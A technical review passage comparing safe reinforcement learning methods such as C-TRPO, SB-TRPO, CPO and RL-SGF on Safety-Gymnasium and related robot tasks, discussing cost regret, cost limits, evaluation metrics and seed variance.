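*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the older Safety Gym on current physics software and added new robots and tasks. It also released SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms from which many later papers take their comparison methods.

The name of a navigation task gives the robot, then the job, then a digit for the difficulty, with level 2 having the most hazards. The Point robot turns and drives forwards or backwards, while Car has two independently driven wheels. In Goal, the robot drives to a series of targets. In Push it moves a box to them, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Circle it drives around a circle without crossing the walls on either side. The robot incurs costs for entering hazard areas, touching pillars, or touching or moving fragile vases.

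In the velocity tasks, robots such as Ant and HalfCheetah earn reward for moving forward but must stay below a speed threshold. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines the cost as 1 for each step above the threshold and 0 otherwise. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* lists thresholds ranging from 0.74 for Hopper to 2.62 for Ant.

The usual cost limit is an undiscounted total of 25 per episode. In a velocity task with 1,000 steps, this allows the robot to exceed the speed limit by any amount on 2.5% of them. Navigation costs are harder to learn from. Kanwar and colleagues point out that the robot gets a cost only when it touches a hazard, so a near miss gives the same signal as staying far away.

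### Final cost and cost regret

Most studies report the reward and cost of the final policy. Final cost says nothing about violations during training, which matter if the robot learns in the real world. Cost regret adds them up:

Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d),

where the sum runs over all training iterations k.

Total cost regret doesn't distinguish brief, severe violations from long, mild ones. Over 500 iterations, a cost regret of 2,500 could come from a policy that is always 5 over the limit, or from one that is 25 over for the first 100 iterations and safe afterwards. The total also depends on the number of iterations, so figures from studies that update their policies at different intervals aren't directly comparable.

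### C-TRPO and nine other methods

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on four velocity and four navigation tasks, using five seeds, 10 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag use an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and CPPO-PID uses a PID-controlled one. CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP are trust-region methods. PCPO projects its policy back to the cost limit, while FOCOPS and CUP project by finding an improved policy and then fitting the network to it. P3O uses an exact penalty, and IPO uses a logarithmic barrier penalty.

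The next table summarises the results in the paper's appendix. The count of safe tasks leaves out Humanoid, where almost every method met the limit. The last column shows the ratio of each method's cost regret to CPO's on the same task, taking the median over all eight tasks.

| Method | Type | Final cost within limit, of 7 tasks | Cost regret relative to CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Exact penalty | 5 | 0.25 |
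| PCPO | Trust region | 4 | 0.58 |
| C-TRPO | Trust region with barrier | 4 | 0.81 |
| CPO | Trust region | 2 | 1 |
| CPPO-PID | PID multiplier | 4 | 1.05 |
| IPO | Barrier penalty | 3 | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lag | Multiplier | 6 | 1.9 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 2 | 2.1 |
| PPO-Lag | Multiplier | 3 | 2.4 |
| CUP | Trust region | 2 | 3.1 |

TRPO-Lag has the best record on final cost but nearly twice CPO's cost regret, which is consistent with the tendency of Lagrange multiplier methods to oscillate around the cost limit before settling. CPO's count makes it look worse than its costs do, since it exceeded the limit by only 0.1 on Ant and 0.7 on Hopper.

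Three tasks show how reward changes the picture. Each entry gives reward, final cost and cost regret.

| Method | HalfCheetah | RacecarCircle | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 3,020 / 27.0 / 228 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1,368 | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1,215 |
| PCPO | 1,228 / 17.0 / 81 | 6.9 / 15.8 / 4,060 | 18.8 / 28.9 / 2,674 |
| C-TRPO | 2,834 / 20.0 / 105 | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 |
| CPO | 2,824 / 23.1 / 1,142 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 |
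| CPPO-PID | 3,036 / 26.5 / 2,094 | 8.1 / 33.3 / 2,574 | 6.1 / 21.8 / 2,234 |
| IPO | 2,811 / 27.4 / 2,351 | 1.5 / 24.6 / 5,927 | 6.6 / 25.6 / 3,496 |
| TRPO-Lag | 2,879 / 25.0 / 2,547 | 34.6 / 20.6 / 4,890 | 18.5 / 28.4 / 4,095 |
| FOCOPS | 2,998 / 36.9 / 3,473 | 24.7 / 21.4 / 6,032 | 17.6 / 33.7 / 5,918 |
| PPO-Lag | 3,034 / 23.2 / 3,340 | 30.9 / 31.7 / 6,322 | 9.4 / 22.5 / 5,136 |
| CUP | 2,917 / 40.7 / 4,720 | 27.6 / 21.6 / 4,775 | 22.4 / 45.2 / 11,716 |

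P3O had the lowest cost regret on six of the eight tasks. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to a wide safety margin that lowers its reward. This explanation fits the navigation tasks, where P3O received almost no reward on RacecarCircle, but on the velocity tasks its reward was about the same as that of the other methods. On Ant, for example, P3O had a reward of 3,123 and a cost regret of 11, compared with 3,099 and 244 for C-TRPO.

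No method dominates on reward, since six methods each came first on at least one task. C-TRPO combines fairly high reward with low cost regret on most tasks. The exception is CarButton, where every method except TRPO-Lag and CPPO-PID finished well over the cost limit, and those two earned no positive reward.

The paper's main comparison uses the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores across tasks and seeds. By this measure, C-TRPO's final policy is safe and CPO's isn't. But C-TRPO exceeded the cost limit on three of the eight tasks, which doesn't show in the average because low costs on other tasks offset it. The interquartile mean also discards the worst quarter of the runs, so it is an odd choice for measuring safety.

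### Results with a limit of zero

Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks, using level 2 for the navigation tasks. They used five seeds and 20 million steps, and set the cost limit to zero. They measured the share of episodes without any violation and the safe reward, which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

They then raised the limit to 15 for four of the other methods on four tasks. The next table gives safe reward and the share of safe episodes. RCPO here is the multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues.

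| Method | Limit | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | None | 7.5 / 99% | 0.33 / 79% | 1.6 / 68% | 48 / 98% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0 | 11 / 81% | −0.49 / 78% | 0.09 / 79% | 1.3 / 33% |
| TRPO-Lag | 15 | 6.8 / 44% | 0.29 / 64% | −0.18 / 82% | 0 / 0% |
| RCPO | 0 | 10 / 90% | −0.48 / 84% | −0.01 / 85% | 7.0 / 67% |
| RCPO | 15 | 9.4 / 61% | 0.43 / 60% | 1.0 / 71% | 0 / 0% |
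| CPO | 0 | 0.96 / 99% | −1.2 / 77% | −1.3 / 86% | −3.8 / 99% |
| CPO | 15 | 8.3 / 54% | 0.24 / 61% | 0.29 / 69% | 0 / 0.1% |
| C-TRPO | 0 | 0.54 / 97% | −1.4 / 83% | −2.2 / 88% | −18 / 97% |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 11 / 69% | 0.48 / 58% | 1.2 / 66% | 0.05 / 0.9% |

With a cost limit of zero, SB-TRPO offered the best compromise between reward and safety on most tasks. CPO and C-TRPO were often safer in navigation but earned negative reward, which can happen because some tasks, such as the Goal tasks, penalise moving away from the target. P3O did better than SB-TRPO on Swimmer, with a safe reward of 94 and 88% of episodes safe, and FOCOPS earned slightly more than SB-TRPO on Hopper, where both were perfectly safe. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks, and SB-TRPO still had a violation in about a third of its Point Goal episodes.

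The comparison is partly unfair to the other methods, because most of them were designed for a positive cost limit. When the limit is zero, a multiplier can never fall, since measured cost can't be negative, and C-TRPO's barrier is never active. With a limit of 15, C-TRPO did almost as well as SB-TRPO on Point Goal, with a safe reward of 1.2 against 1.6 and nearly the same share of safe episodes. But on Car Circle and Swimmer, the higher limit made C-TRPO much less safe.

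### RL-SGF, CPO and a primal-dual method

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method, RL-SGF, on a simpler problem of their own, in which a robot crosses a square with five obstacles. In the notation used for CPO, where c is the current excess over the limit and b the cost gradient, each parameter change x must satisfy

αhc + bᵀx + ‖x‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

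where α and h are settings. The last term allows for curvature in the cost, which CPO's linear prediction ignores. With exact estimates and a small enough h, a safe policy provably stays safe.

The experiments compared RL-SGF with CPO and with a primal-dual method, also called the multiplier approach. All three used the same estimates from fresh runs, with no learned critic. The next table gives average return at the end of training and the share of policies during training whose measured cost was within the limit, averaged over five runs.

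| Method | Robot that moves in any direction | Robot that has to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | −53.0 / 26.7% | −60.5 / 2.2% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.5 / 85.4% | −60.7 / 83.3% |
| CPO | −41.3 / 99.88% | −61.5 / 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −40.0 / 99.96% | −48.0 / 99.83% |

CPO and RL-SGF were both safe almost throughout, and RL-SGF got a clearly higher return with the robot that has to steer. The primal-dual results are weaker evidence about multipliers in general, because changing only the starting multiplier raised the share of safe policies from 2% to 83% in one case. The primal-dual method also used a policy step size of 0.001, while RL-SGF's could be as large as 0.5, which may explain much of the gap in return. The CPO version tested was also slightly nonstandard, since it measured distance between parameters instead of KL divergence.

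The study also varied the number of episodes used for each estimate. Even with 10 episodes, fewer than 0.4% of RL-SGF's policies were unsafe, and with 400 episodes none were. Varying the number of episodes isolates the effect of sampling noise, but only for RL-SGF.

These rankings omit the comparison that excludes unsafe policies, because the abstract of *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives no figures for sTRPO's lead over seven other methods.

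### Which errors the benchmarks contain

Safety-Gymnasium returns the true cost at every step, along with the observation and reward. The methods compared by Milosevic and colleagues and by Kanwar and colleagues learn from this cost and are scored on it. None of these methods plans with a learned environment model. The agents in Mestres and colleagues' study also receive the true cost. These comparisons therefore include no equivalent of a cost function that follows Model A, B or C.

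The remaining errors come from critics, finite samples and the approximations in each update. SB-TRPO's results without a critic suggest that critic error may not be the largest source.

None of these comparisons tests several kinds of method under the same deliberate corruption of costs or critics. Milosevic and colleagues test noisy costs only on C-TRPO, and tests in perturbed environments change the dynamics, not the costs.

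When Kanwar and colleagues changed the cost limit, they came close to running such a test, although they didn't design it as one. A learner compares its estimated cost with the limit, so raising the limit from 0 to 15 has the same effect as keeping it at 0 with a feasibility estimate that is 15 too low, except in C-TRPO's recovery threshold. Read this way, the results show that neither a trust region nor a barrier protects against a constant feasibility error. On Car Circle, the share of safe episodes fell by 37 percentage points for TRPO-Lag, 29 for RCPO, 45 for CPO and 28 for C-TRPO. On Swimmer, all four methods ended with almost no safe episodes.

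An experimenter could simulate a scale error for CPO by changing the cost limit, since halving every recorded cost is equivalent to doubling the limit.

### Formulation, tuning and chance

Results often vary as much within a formulation as between formulations. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag both use an ordinary Lagrange multiplier and differ mainly in how they update the policy. On Hopper, TRPO-Lag earned a reward of 701 with a cost of 13.7, while PPO-Lag earned 240 with a cost of 38.8. CPO and FOCOPS start from almost the same trust-region problem, but FOCOPS had three times CPO's cost regret on HalfCheetah.

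The ablation by Milosevic and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the formulation itself affects results. In it, C-TRPO without its stricter recovery rule still had lower cost regret than CPO with that rule. Most other comparisons change several things at once. For example, Kanwar and colleagues chose SB-TRPO's safety setting β after a small search but used SafePO's defaults for the other methods. They also used 50 iterations to calculate each update direction for SB-TRPO, compared with 15 for CPO and C-TRPO.

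A method's settings can affect benchmark results more than the choice of method. When Kanwar and colleagues gave SB-TRPO a critic and raised β from 0.75 to 0.8, its safe reward on Point Goal fell from 5.0 to 1.7, while the share of safe episodes rose from 51% to 69%.

Five seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty. The interval for C-TRPO's reward on Hopper runs from about 830 to 1,720, and the interval for CUP's cost regret on CarButton runs from about 12,900 to 44,200. On PointGoal, C-TRPO's final cost was 29.6 in its original paper but 23.3 in the same group's follow-up, so it exceeded the limit in the first and met it in the second. PPO-Lag's reward on PointGoal was 9.4 in Milosevic and colleagues' study and 21.8 in Belouadah and colleagues' study, at nearly the same cost, although both used five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25.

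All the methods in these comparisons are on-policy, so the use of old data does not explain the differences between their results, and the rankings may not carry over to off-policy methods, whose critics face a harder problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, made comparisons of off-policy methods fairer by implementing them in a single training system, with the same kind of cost signal and the same limit for every task. The methods they included correct actions, switch to a recovery policy or optimise under constraints.

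Off-policy results may not be comparable with the tables above, even when the task names match. In its navigation tasks, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* made each simulation step 2.5 times as long to speed up learning, as CAL and another earlier method had done. A robot moving at the same speed then crosses a hazard in 40% as many steps and incurs 40% of the cost, but it also covers more ground in an episode with the same number of steps.

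An experimenter could directly test the effect of an omitted cost in Safety-Gymnasium with little extra work. The level 2 Goal tasks contain both hazards and vases, so the experimenter could remove the vases from the training cost but still count them in the final score.
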